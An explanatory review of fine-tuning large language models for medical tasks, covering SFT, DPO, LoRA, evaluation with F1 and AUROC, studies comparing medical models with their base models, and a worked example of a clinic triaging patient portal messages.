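# Fine-tuning large language models for medical tasks: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and clinical use

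## What fine-tuning a medical language model involves

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In medicine, people use it to make a model better at a particular text task, such as sorting messages, condensing notes or suggesting a diagnosis. The two usual methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

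When patients write to a clinic through an online portal, most messages can wait until the next day, but a few are urgent. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical assistants or care coordinators usually read the messages first and pass some on to a physician, whose inbox already holds laboratory results and refill requests. The study's sample of 2,000 messages came from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and excluded purely administrative messages. Physicians found a hazard in 165 of the 2,000.

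The clinic wants software that reads each message on arrival and flags the urgent ones. A health system in central Illinois set out to build such a tool. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) used 280 real, de-identified messages that hospital physicians had helped to label. Their system also sorted messages by topic, but urgency alone is enough to explain how the training works.

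### From predicting text to answering a question

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Türkoğlu (2026) explains this training cycle in plain terms in *Large Language Models*. To write, the model adds one token, takes the lengthened text as its new input, and repeats.

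A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text but does not reliably respond to it. Given a patient's message about chest pain, it may write more of the message instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, and a clinic would normally begin with a model that has already had this training. The starting model is the one the clinic begins with, and the tuned model is the result of the clinic's own training. A general model is one that has not been specialised for medicine, and the strongest general models are known as frontier models.

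The later stages of training take far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu cites OpenAI's figures in petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for InstructGPT, the version OpenAI trained to follow instructions, took 4.9. A clinic cannot afford pretraining, but it can often afford SFT, at least on a small model.

### What each further stage adds

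Continued pretraining repeats next-word prediction on a large body of medical text, such as journal articles or clinical guidelines, before any training on task examples. It can make a model more familiar with the abbreviations and drug names in the clinic's messages, but it cannot teach the model what this clinic counts as urgent, because the text doesn't cover that. According to *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), medical models typically get continued pretraining first and then SFT on sets of questions and answers. Published papers use these terms loosely. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* (Medeiros Neto, Barros and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers said they had pretrained a model when they had fine-tuned an already pretrained one.

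SFT needs example prompts with reference answers. In the format that Shifa and colleagues used, an urgency example consists of a fixed instruction, a patient's message and the label Yes or No. The instruction tells the model that it sorts messages from a patient portal and should answer yes if a message is medically urgent and no otherwise. Training raises the probability of the correct label, given the instruction and the message. Over many examples, the weights change so that the model sorts messages more as the physicians do. The same procedure works when the reference answer is a whole paragraph. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as, in many ways, simply training a model to mimic.

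Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only good answers. Suppose the clinic also wants draft replies, and a patient writes about a swollen calf after a long flight. One draft tells the patient to be seen today. Another, equally fluent and polite, recommends rest and a raised leg. A clinician who marks the first as preferred and the second as rejected has made a preference pair. Preference optimization means training on such judgements, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is its simplest common form. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, serves as a baseline that limits how far the answers can move from where they started. For a yes-or-no task, the rejected answer is the wrong label, which is how Savage and colleagues built their pairs for message triage.

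DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training and its weights are updated based on their scores. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a simple program that checks whether the answer matches a known label. A widely used recent variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main ingredients of modern training after pretraining, with DPO typically coming after SFT. This order is customary but not required, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes recent systems that combine these methods in increasingly elaborate sequences.

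### Prompting and retrieval

The clinic could skip fine-tuning and prompt a general model instead, which means sending it the instruction together with each new message. Adding a few sorted messages to the instruction as examples is called few-shot prompting. In *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting was the most common approach in the research they reviewed, used in 278 studies, or over 60% of the total.

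With retrieval, software searches a store of documents, which might include the clinic's own triage protocol, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt when someone asks a question. If the protocol changes, staff replace the document and the model has the new version the same day. A fine-tuned model would need new examples and another round of training.

Prompting and retrieval don't change the model's weights, so both are easy to undo by removing the prompt or the documents. However, the instruction has to accompany every message, and if the retrieval system fetches the wrong page, the model works from that page. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain in the model, including any unintended ones. A clinic can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model and then giving it retrieved documents.

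### Why one graphics card can be enough

A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning changes every number. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and adds a pair of thin matrices alongside some of them, each long in one dimension and only a few numbers wide in the other. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. The product of each pair is a full-sized matrix of corrections, which the software adds to the frozen original.

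A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of thin tables of width 16 holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. But the corrections can only take fairly simple forms, because so few numbers generate all of them.

This matters most for memory. To train a model, a graphics card must hold the weights and, for every weight being changed, the size of the next adjustment and usually a running record of earlier ones. In full fine-tuning, this extra data takes up more memory than the model itself. LoRA adds almost none, which leaves mainly the frozen model, and developers can shrink that by storing each number with less precision. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, a project on emergency records of stroke patients, used LoRA with a width of 16 and stored its model at four bits per number, which cut the memory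 it needed from about 16 gigabytes to 4. Training on 450 annotated records took about six hours on local hardware. Türkoğlu reports that QLoRA, which combines LoRA with four-bit storage, has made it possible to fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights in under 48 gigabytes.

*Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, a paper on scan reports, used only models of 1 to 14 billion weights, small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090. It notes that most UK hospitals are unlikely to have even that.

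### The tasks, and two ways to score them

Medical fine-tuning often involves classification, triage, summarisation, report writing and translation. In classification, the model applies a strict written criterion. In one task set by Savage and colleagues, it had to separate patients with both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms, which together suggest an infection, from patients with the white cells alone. Triage is similar, but its criterion is abstract, because a list of words isn't enough to determine whether a message is urgent or whether a physician, rather than a medical assistant, should answer it. Summarisation condenses a document for a particular reader, such as when a hospital discharge note is reduced to two or three sentences for an internist. Report writing and translation are closely related to summarisation. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, from Lausanne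 University Hospital, tested text generation, medical translation, the extraction of facts from records, and decision support.

Diagnosis identifies the disease that explains a patient's symptoms, history and test results, and treatment advice recommends what to do about it. Risk prediction estimates how a patient will fare, or grades a condition that is relevant to the outcome. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* describes a LoRA-tuned model that takes a patient summary and returns the grade, from I to V, that anaesthetists assign before an operation. A language model can also extract the inputs for another model's prediction, as in the stroke project, where it pulled the facts out of the notes and a separate statistical model used them to predict the outcome.

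When the answer is a label, plain accuracy can mislead. Of the 2,000 messages that Basu and colleagues collected, 1,835 contained no hazard, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right almost 92% of the time and would miss every dangerous message. The F1 score avoids this trap. It combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are hazardous, with recall, the share of hazardous messages that the model flags:

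F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model flags 200 of these messages and 120 of the flags are right. Its precision is 120 out of 200, or 0.60, and its recall is 120 out of 165, or 0.73. Its F1 score is 0.66. A perfect model would score 1, while the silent program scores 0 because it finds nothing. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a clinic may well care far more about a missed heart attack than about an unnecessary phone call.

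An F1 score is calculated at one particular cut-off between "flag" and "don't flag". Many models can also score how likely a message is to be urgent, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those scores rank the messages. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent message scores higher than a randomly chosen routine one. Suppose two urgent messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three routine ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The urgent message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is five sixths, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Even with a good AUROC, the clinic still has to decide where to put the cut-off.

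Neither measure is much use for summaries or drafted replies, which have no single right label. These outputs need human graders or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers.

### Who does the tuning

Laboratories and technology companies tune models for other people to use, often at a larger scale than a clinic would attempt. *MED42-v2* (Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues, 2024) reports that M42, a health company in Abu Dhabi, used 16 NVIDIA H100 data-centre cards for the SFT of its smaller models and 48 for its larger ones. Hospitals and their university partners tune for a local task, and privacy often limits which models they can use. The Lausanne group could not send patient data to outside services, so it considered only open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and only those with up to 24 billion weights. The Illinois group instead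 used the hospital's labelled messages to tune OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, inside a secure cloud environment.

Open medical chat models are recent. *Do No Harm?* (2026) dates ChatDoctor to March 2023 and MedAlpaca and PMC-LLaMA to April 2023. According to *Echocardiography Report Translation and Inference Based on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA Models*, ChatDoctor was a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights, tuned on more than 100,000 real exchanges between doctors and patients. M42 released its first Med42 model in October 2023 using SFT alone, then added DPO in the versions of June and August 2024. For Meditron-70B, the Swiss university EPFL focused on continued pretraining, using data that included curated clinical guidelines. Google followed in 2025 with MedGemma, which is built on the general model Gemma 3 and handles medical images as well as text (*MedGemma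 Technical Report*, 2025). Most of these developers published weights but not everything used to produce them. In May 2026 Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, also at EPFL, released what they call the first fully open medical models, with the training data and code for both the starting model and the medical tuning. On 3 December 2026, in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, Mohta and Golden (2026) presented Google's successor to MedGemma, meant for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), it builds on Gemma 4, consults patient records and cites the guidelines it relies on.

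The clinic has plenty of models to choose from and is able to train one. It still has to find out whether fine-tuning would help with its messages and, if so, whether SFT is enough or DPO is worth the extra work. Savage and colleagues found little guidance on that choice when they studied it in 2025. Before the model sorts any real messages, someone also has to decide how many missed emergencies are too many, and it is not obvious who that should be.

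## Deciding whether to fine-tune

A clinic that wants a model fine-tuned for medicine can download one that another organisation has already trained on medical text, such as Med42 or Meditron, or train a general model on its own labelled messages. Most ready-made medical models do worse on at least some clinical text than the general models they came from, while some models tuned for a single hospital task have outperformed general models many times their size.

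### Medical models against their own starting models

The cleanest test of medical training is to compare a medical model with the model it started from, because the training is the only difference between them. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for ten medical language models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Most had continued pretraining on articles from PubMed, the public index of biomedical papers. A few had also trained on exam questions and chat-style exchanges.

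The researchers also chose the best prompt for each model separately. They tested 110 prompts, combining ten generated question layouts and a default one with ten sets of worked examples, and kept the prompt that scored best on a separate set of questions. This changed the results. When they chose the prompt to suit the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B and used the same prompt for its base model, Clinical-Camel won on 54.5% of the medical-knowledge datasets and never lost. When each model had its own prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on 36.4%. On one dataset, the two models' best layouts differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash marks set off the words "Question" and "Answer".

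On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt (the 3-shot setting), the medical models did significantly better than their starting models in 8 of 30 cases (26.7%), tied in 5 (16.7%) and did significantly worse in 17 (56.7%). The 30 cases are ten models tested on three datasets. Two of the datasets ask what an abbreviation in a note means, and the third asks whether one statement follows from another. Datasets with full-length notes were left out because the notes left no room in the prompt for examples. The test without examples covered eight datasets, and the results were more even, with 28% wins, 36% ties and 36% losses.

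Some of the losses reflected the format of the answers more than medical knowledge. The scoring required an exact answer, so a response that rambled or repeated the list of options scored zero. Constrained decoding, which allows a model to output only the letter of one of the options, reduced the 3-shot losses on notes from 56.7% to 43.3% and raised the wins to 33.3%. Medical training had apparently made some of these models worse at answering in the form requested. That is still a fault in a tool that has to return Yes or No, but it is easier to fix than missing knowledge.

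*Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş et al., 2025) compared 12 medical models with their starting models on six clinical tasks. Eleven did worse than their starting models on at least one task, and four did worse on every task they attempted. Three of the tasks used short texts and included condensing a patient's question and listing the problems in a note. The other three used long texts and involved answering questions about a patient file, explaining a discharge summary, and assigning diagnosis codes to it.

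The table shows score changes, in points, for five of the models that Dada and colleagues tested. The exam column averages the changes that earlier publications reported on three standard sets of medical questions.

| Medical model | Exam questions | Short clinical texts | Long clinical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | +4.57 | +2.93 | +2.70 |
| Med42-8B | +0.47 | +2.51 | −1.40 |
| Aloe-8B-Alpha | +2.21 | −5.87 | −8.67 |
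| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.46 | −4.78 | −10.45 |
| Med42-70B | +2.80 | −7.57 | −15.14 |

All five models had improved on exams, which are what developers usually report. The biggest losses on long texts came from models making things up. In one test, the correct response was to say that the patient file did not contain the requested information, and Med42-70B scored 79 points below its starting model. In the coding task, some models produced diagnosis codes that do not exist, apparently by counting upwards from a real one. Models also got stuck repeating the same words.

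Nearly all the gains were in models built on an early version of Mistral 7B, which was weak compared with the other starting models. Its successor, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, had no medical training and still beat all three medical versions of the earlier model on every long-text task. Those developers would have gained more by waiting for the next general release than they did from medical training. Data quality may also matter. Internist.ai, whose developers trained it on carefully selected material, had the largest average gain on long texts, at 5.52 points. But it is only one model, and it lost almost 16 points on condensing patients' questions.

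*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, reached a similar conclusion using clinical tasks and case challenges from two medical journals. On cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, OpenBioLLM-8B got 30% right, against 64.3% for the general Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 70-billion-weight versions scored about the same on cases from JAMA, at 66.4% and 65% respectively. The medical models were also more likely to make things up. The study used the same suite of clinical tests as Dada and colleagues, so it is only partly independent confirmation. In a less closely related study, *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), the medical models BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM also scored below their general counterparts. The task was to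 judge how well articles reported clinical trials, and the medical models had trained on similar text. However, most of the answers were in the articles, so extra medical knowledge could add little.

### Hospital records and vital signs

Those studies mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since moved towards reinforcement learning and towards training on reference answers that include the reasoning steps. Two 2026 studies included models trained in these newer ways, and their results are more mixed.

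*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, a test built from 1,000 real hospital admissions. Each question gives the model the patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and medicines on admission. The model must then pick from eight options either the drugs missing from a partly hidden prescription list or the procedures the patient underwent. Some of the wrong drugs have a known dangerous interaction with the right one.

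Google's MedGemma-4B averaged 0.516 on eight existing benchmarks, most of them exam-style, up from 0.440 for its starting model. On the hospital records in MR-Bench, it scored 0.269, down from the starting model's 0.371. m1-7B also improved on exams and did worse on the hospital records, but its drop from 0.404 to 0.391 may well be noise. Ren and colleagues describe a systematic divergence between exams and records, but their table supports this only in part, since all nine medical models built on Meta's Llama improved on the hospital records, from about 0.29 to between 0.35 and 0.43.

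The choice of starting model explains much of this. HuatuoGPT-o1 has two versions made with the same method. The Llama version improved from 0.285 to 0.373, while the version built on Qwen-2.5, a much stronger starting model, improved only from 0.404 to 0.410. The untuned Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, averaged 0.436, higher than any of the medical models. The best large general model in the test, GPT-5, reached 0.641, and stronger ones have come out since.

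*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tests the more basic skill of working with a patient's vital signs. The model must find a reading, do arithmetic with several, identify when a reading first crossed a threshold, or count the abnormal ones. The same readings appear as structured data, in a sentence with fixed wording, and in wording taken from real notes.

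Medical models usually did worse than the models they were trained from. On structured data, MedGemma-4B answered 1.56% of the comparison questions correctly, while the general model it came from answered 63.45%. On arithmetic, MediPhi scored 22% and its starting model scored 75.83%. Medical training may not explain all of either gap. Comparison questions require an exact date and time, so MedGemma-4B's low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The results also label MediPhi's starting model, but not MediPhi, as running in reasoning mode.

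The exceptions were UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, whose developers had trained them on worked reasoning. On structured data, their Llama starting model got 18.36% of the comparison questions right, UltraMedical got 27.23% and HuatuoGPT-o1 got 49.61%. Both also roughly doubled the starting model's score on counting. But when the readings appeared in the wording of real notes, which are what hospitals have, UltraMedical dropped below its starting model on all four kinds of question, including finding a value (66.25% against 88.75%). HuatuoGPT-o1 kept a small lead on comparison and counting. Training on reasoning seems to protect some abilities that other medical training damages, though two models are limited evidence.

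### What more medical reading adds

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, November 2026) helps to show why these models can seem better than they are. The researchers continued pretraining eight general Qwen models, from 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text from the web. They then blended each result with its original model so that it would keep following instructions. At 18 points along the way, they measured accuracy on medical exam questions and had a model judge choose between the new answers and the old ones.

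The judge's preference reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept improving to the end. So a model stopped early may already sound like a German doctor but have learned little of the medical knowledge. The difference in timing is tentative, because only six models allowed the comparison (p = 0.06).

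Only two of the eight models scored higher after training on health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. Training still had some practical benefit. When the judge compared the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with a version twice its size without this training, the smaller model's preference score rose from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity. The models also kept their general abilities, perhaps because of the blending. Clinical German is probably a more promising target for this kind of training than clinical English, which general models have seen far more of. Even so, Doll and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the best tool where factual precision is the main concern, and that retrieval is a natural complement.

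### Tuning for one local task

Lang1 is the largest example on the other side. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, pretrained this family of models, with 100 million to 7 billion weights, on 80 billion tokens from its own records and 627 billion from the internet. Its researchers then created five tasks from 668,331 notes. Four were to predict readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay and whether an insurer would refuse the claim. The fifth was to code the patient's other illnesses.

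Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five tasks, with AUROCs from 0.366 (worse than guessing) to 0.717. They were better at predicting death, perhaps because notes about dying patients usually make the danger clear. After fine-tuning, the Lang1 model with 1 billion weights beat untuned models up to 671 times its size by 1.66% to 23.66% in AUROC. It also beat general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same task training, by 3.64% to 6.75%.

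The second comparison suggests that medical pretraining can help after all, if the text is a hospital's own records rather than widely available journal articles. Most clinics could not do this kind of pretraining, so their realistic option is fine-tuning alone.

A study on detecting complications around surgery is closer to what a clinic could attempt. Its model, with 4 billion weights, started with an F1 score of about 0.22. A better prompting strategy raised that to 0.50, and LoRA raised it to 0.61. Prompting therefore accounted for about 0.28 of the total gain of 0.39. Comparing the tuned model only with the first prompt would have made the whole gain look like the result of fine-tuning. The remaining 0.11 is worth having, but it may or may not justify the work of labelling the data.

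Older results also favour fine-tuning for a specific task. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, a systematic review, describes a study by Lehman and colleagues in which BioClinRoBERTa, a model pretrained on clinical text and then fine-tuned, beat larger general models, including GPT-3, on three clinical tasks. But ClinicRealm, a benchmark of clinical prediction, found that newer general models without fine-tuning did better on clinical notes than older fine-tuned models in the BERT family, which includes BioClinRoBERTa. On structured data, such as tables of laboratory values, conventional models still did better when they had plenty of training examples.

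ClinicRealm and Lang1 do not directly contradict each other, because ClinicRealm's tuned models were small and several years old, whereas Lang1 was new and had trained on the hospital's own records. ClinicRealm does show that a tuned model can lose its advantage over time, so a clinic that tuned a BERT model some years ago may now get better results from a general model it has never trained.

### Why the two sets of results differ

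The best explanation comes from a second experiment by Jeong and colleagues, which used LoRA to fine-tune the same medical models and their starting models on each task. The training sets for the questions on clinical notes ranged from about 320 examples to more than 11,000. After fine-tuning, the medical models no longer did worse than their starting models, but they had almost no advantage either. On clinical notes, the two tied in 90.7% of cases. Both kinds of model, at every size, did well on tasks where many of them had done badly from a prompt alone.

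So training on the task helped, and earlier medical training made almost no difference, though it raised accuracy on exam-style questions by an average of 1.6%. The experiment tested only LoRA, and only on questions with a fixed set of answers, so results might differ for full fine-tuning or for writing summaries. But for a task like sorting messages, the experiment fits the clinic's case closely.

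The training data explains much of this. Almost all of the medical models relied on PubMed, which Jeong and colleagues note is often already in the pretraining collections for general models. Training a model on the same articles again adds little. Labelled local examples contain information that no public text does, such as what the physicians at one clinic regard as urgent, or which patients came back to one hospital within a month.

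The two kinds of training also carry different risks. A ready-made medical model has to handle whatever its users ask, so any damage to its ability to follow instructions affects everything they use it for. A model tuned to answer Yes or No to patient messages can get worse at writing discharge summaries without the clinic noticing, but this matters only if someone starts using it to write them.

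In a 2026 Nature Medicine comparison that often comes up in this argument, general frontier models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI assistant, two commercial products that answer clinicians' questions. This is very little evidence about whether fine-tuning works, because the study did not compare any model before and after tuning. The products also search medical literature, follow their makers' instructions and present answers in a particular style, and any of these could lower a score. The result is a reason to test an expensive specialised product before buying it.

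### A procedure for the clinic

This evidence supports trying a strong general model with a good prompt first, then adding retrieval if facts are missing, and fine-tuning only for the problems that remain. Savage and colleagues also present fine-tuning as the option for cases where prompting is not enough.

The clinic should first set aside labelled messages for testing, which it will need whether or not it fine-tunes. About 8% of messages in the Medicaid sample described earlier contained a hazard, so the clinic would need roughly 600 messages to get 50 hazardous ones. With 50, each missed hazard lowers recall by two percentage points, and a difference of two or three missed hazards between models could easily be due to chance.

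The next step is to make a serious effort to improve the prompt. Jeong and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for each prompt they tried, on two to four graphics cards, so their full search of 110 combinations would take between nine hours and a little over a day. A clinic can do something simpler, such as writing down the rules its staff already use. In *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering*, Tao, Satija and colleagues (2026) set up both prompting and fine-tuning for 16 fixed questions about studies of HIV drug resistance. Prompting required if-then rules for each question, while fine-tuning required 4,000 answers with explanations, 16 for each of 250 studies. Writing the rules takes less work, which is a good reason to do it first.

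If the best prompt still falls short, someone has to read the errors, because they call for different remedies.

| What goes wrong | Example | Try first | Fine-tune if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The model does not have the clinic's rule on fever after chemotherapy | Retrieval of the protocol | Rarely the right remedy |
| The form is wrong | It writes a paragraph where the software expects Yes or No | Constrained decoding | The output is long and must follow a house style |
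| Local judgement differs | It flags every mention of dizziness, and the physicians don't | Written rules and a few sorted messages in the prompt | The pattern takes more examples to convey than a prompt can hold |
| The answer lies in the future | It cannot tell which patients will be readmitted | A conventional statistical model, if the data are in tables | The useful information is in the notes and past outcomes are on file |

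Fine-tuning is the natural choice for the last two rows if the gap appears on the test set and is large enough to matter. None of these studies gives a figure for how large the gap must be. For urgent messages, that depends on how much harm a missed emergency would do, which is for the clinic's physicians to judge.

If messages may not leave the building, or if there are so many that a frontier model would be too expensive, the clinic has to use a small model on its own hardware. Small models gain more from task training because they start with lower accuracy, as the surgical study's 4-billion-weight model did. The clinic should then compare the small model with its best prompt against the same model after tuning. It should still run the frontier model on test messages that it is allowed to share, or on invented ones, to learn how much accuracy it is giving up.

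A clinic that decides to fine-tune should normally start from the best recent general model that fits its hardware. It can also try a medical model, which adds little work once the training examples exist. But a medical label is a poor reason to prefer a model. The results above cover only the first MedGemma, so MedGemma 2 needs the same test against its own starting model, Gemma 4.

The clinic should also keep its test messages after the decision and run them again when a much stronger general model is released. If the new model does as well as the tuned one with only a prompt, the clinic can stop maintaining its own model.

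## How SFT and DPO change a model

A clinic that fine-tunes a model has to choose what the training rewards. SFT rewards the model for making the reference answer more probable. DPO rewards it for making a better answer more probable relative to a worse one, which can happen even while the better answer itself becomes less probable.

### What SFT rewards

Take the patient with a swollen calf after a long flight, and suppose the reference answer is "Come in today". If each word is one token, the model assigns a probability to "Come" as the first word, then to "in" after "Come", then to "today" after "Come in". Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which in SFT adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

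SFT loss = −log p(Come) − log p(in, after "Come") − log p(today, after "Come in")

All logarithms here are natural. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.7 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 2.5. Most of the loss comes from "today", so training changes the model most to make that word more likely. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain of every word in the reference answer.

The SFT loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the words in the example, not on how it divides the rest among other words. Suppose two models both give "today" a probability of 0.2, but one gives most of the remainder to "now" and the other to "Friday". Their loss on this word is the same, even though a swollen calf after a flight may mean a blood clot, which would make "now" a good answer and "Friday" a dangerous one. Training takes probability from both alternatives to make room for "today",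 because the example contains no information about how bad each one is.

This matters more for drafted replies, which can be good or bad in many ways, than for labels. When the only sensible answers are Yes and No, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study from outside medicine, tests whether a model's advice serves what the user is trying to achieve. It follows one open general model, OLMo-2 7B, through its training stages. On one family of prompts, the failure rate was 52.3% both before and after SFT, then fell to 13.8% after DPO. On another, where the model had mostly failed to follow instructions at all, SFT brought most of the improvement. OLMo-2's developers used different data at each stage, so some of the effect may come from the data rather than the training method.

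### Turning preferences into a loss

Before DPO, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separately trained reward model scores the outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss, computed directly on the preference pairs, has the same ideal solution as that method.

**A model of preferences.** The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

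chance of preferring A = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If "Come in today" has a reward of 2 and "Come in Friday" has a reward of 0, physicians should prefer "today" about 88% of the time. If the rewards were equal, they would split evenly.

**A reward with a penalty.** Let p be the probabilities of the model in training and q those of the frozen reference model. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

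average r(answer) − β × average log(p(answer) ÷ q(answer))

Both averages are taken over answers written by the model in training. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Beta (β) sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or give every prompt the same high-scoring answer.

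**The reward in terms of probabilities.** This problem has an exact solution:

p(answer) = q(answer) × exp(r(answer) ÷ β) ÷ Z

The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes "today" 20% of the time and "Friday" 80% of the time, and these replies have rewards of 1 and 0 respectively. At a beta of 1, the ideal model writes "today" 40% of the time. This rises to 65% at a beta of 0.5 and to over 99.9% at 0.1.

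For real text, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works in reverse, giving the reward from the probabilities:

r(answer) = β × log(p(answer) ÷ q(answer)) + β × log Z

**The loss.** Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, and Z cancels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the physician's actual choice:

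DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) ÷ q(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ q(rejected))])

Every term is now easy to compute, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the same word-by-word sum as in SFT, with the sign reversed. The software computes four such sums for each pair, one for each answer under each model.

Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change is larger when the model favors the rejected answer more than the reference model does. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one likelihood and lowered the other without this weighting, the model produced summaries that repeated the word "when" over and over.

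On summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Further SFT on only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the results, which suggests that the rejected summaries contained useful information. These tests used models with up to 6 billion weights and no medical text.

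### Beta, and why DPO usually follows SFT

Beta determines how far the gap between the two log-probabilities must widen before a pair stops having much effect on training. If the gap has widened by 6 since the start, then at a beta of 1 the weight on that pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0025, and it has almost no further effect. At a beta of 0.1, the weight is still 0.35, so the pair continues to change the model. A low beta therefore allows larger changes, both wanted and unwanted.

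Rafailov and colleagues set DPO's beta parameter to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives a range of 0 to 2 and recommends starting at about 1, although its worked example uses 0.1. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning service to new users, but the advice to try several values applies to any software. A clinic should compare these values on held-out messages.

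One reason DPO usually starts from an SFT model is that its derivation assumes the reference model generated the answers in the preference pairs. If the answers came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred answers, to bring it closer to the data.

The other reason to run SFT before DPO is that DPO's loss measures only change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 10 higher than for the preferred one. If training narrows that gap by 6, the loss falls as much as it would for any other pair with the same shift, yet the rejected answer is still about 55 times as likely as the preferred one. SFT directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, so DPO has less to correct. OpenAI recommends first running SFT on some of the preferred answers, which it says makes DPO more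 stable and reduces the size of the changes DPO has to make.

### When the good answer becomes less likely

Return to the swollen calf, with "Come in today" as the preferred answer and "Come in Friday" as the rejected one. The first two words have the same probability in both answers and cancel, so only the third word matters. Hold the first two fixed, and suppose the reference model gives "today" a probability of 0.20 and "Friday" 0.30. With beta at 0.1, two possible results of training look like this:

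| Change in log-probability | "today" | "Friday" | All other words | Gap widens by | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred +1, rejected −5 | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.437 |
| Preferred −3, rejected −10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 7 | 0.403 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the model now writes "today" only 1% of the time. Nearly all the probability has moved to words that no physician compared. The loss is 0.403 whether those words are mostly "now", which would not harm the patient, or mostly "Monday", which would mean the model has got worse.

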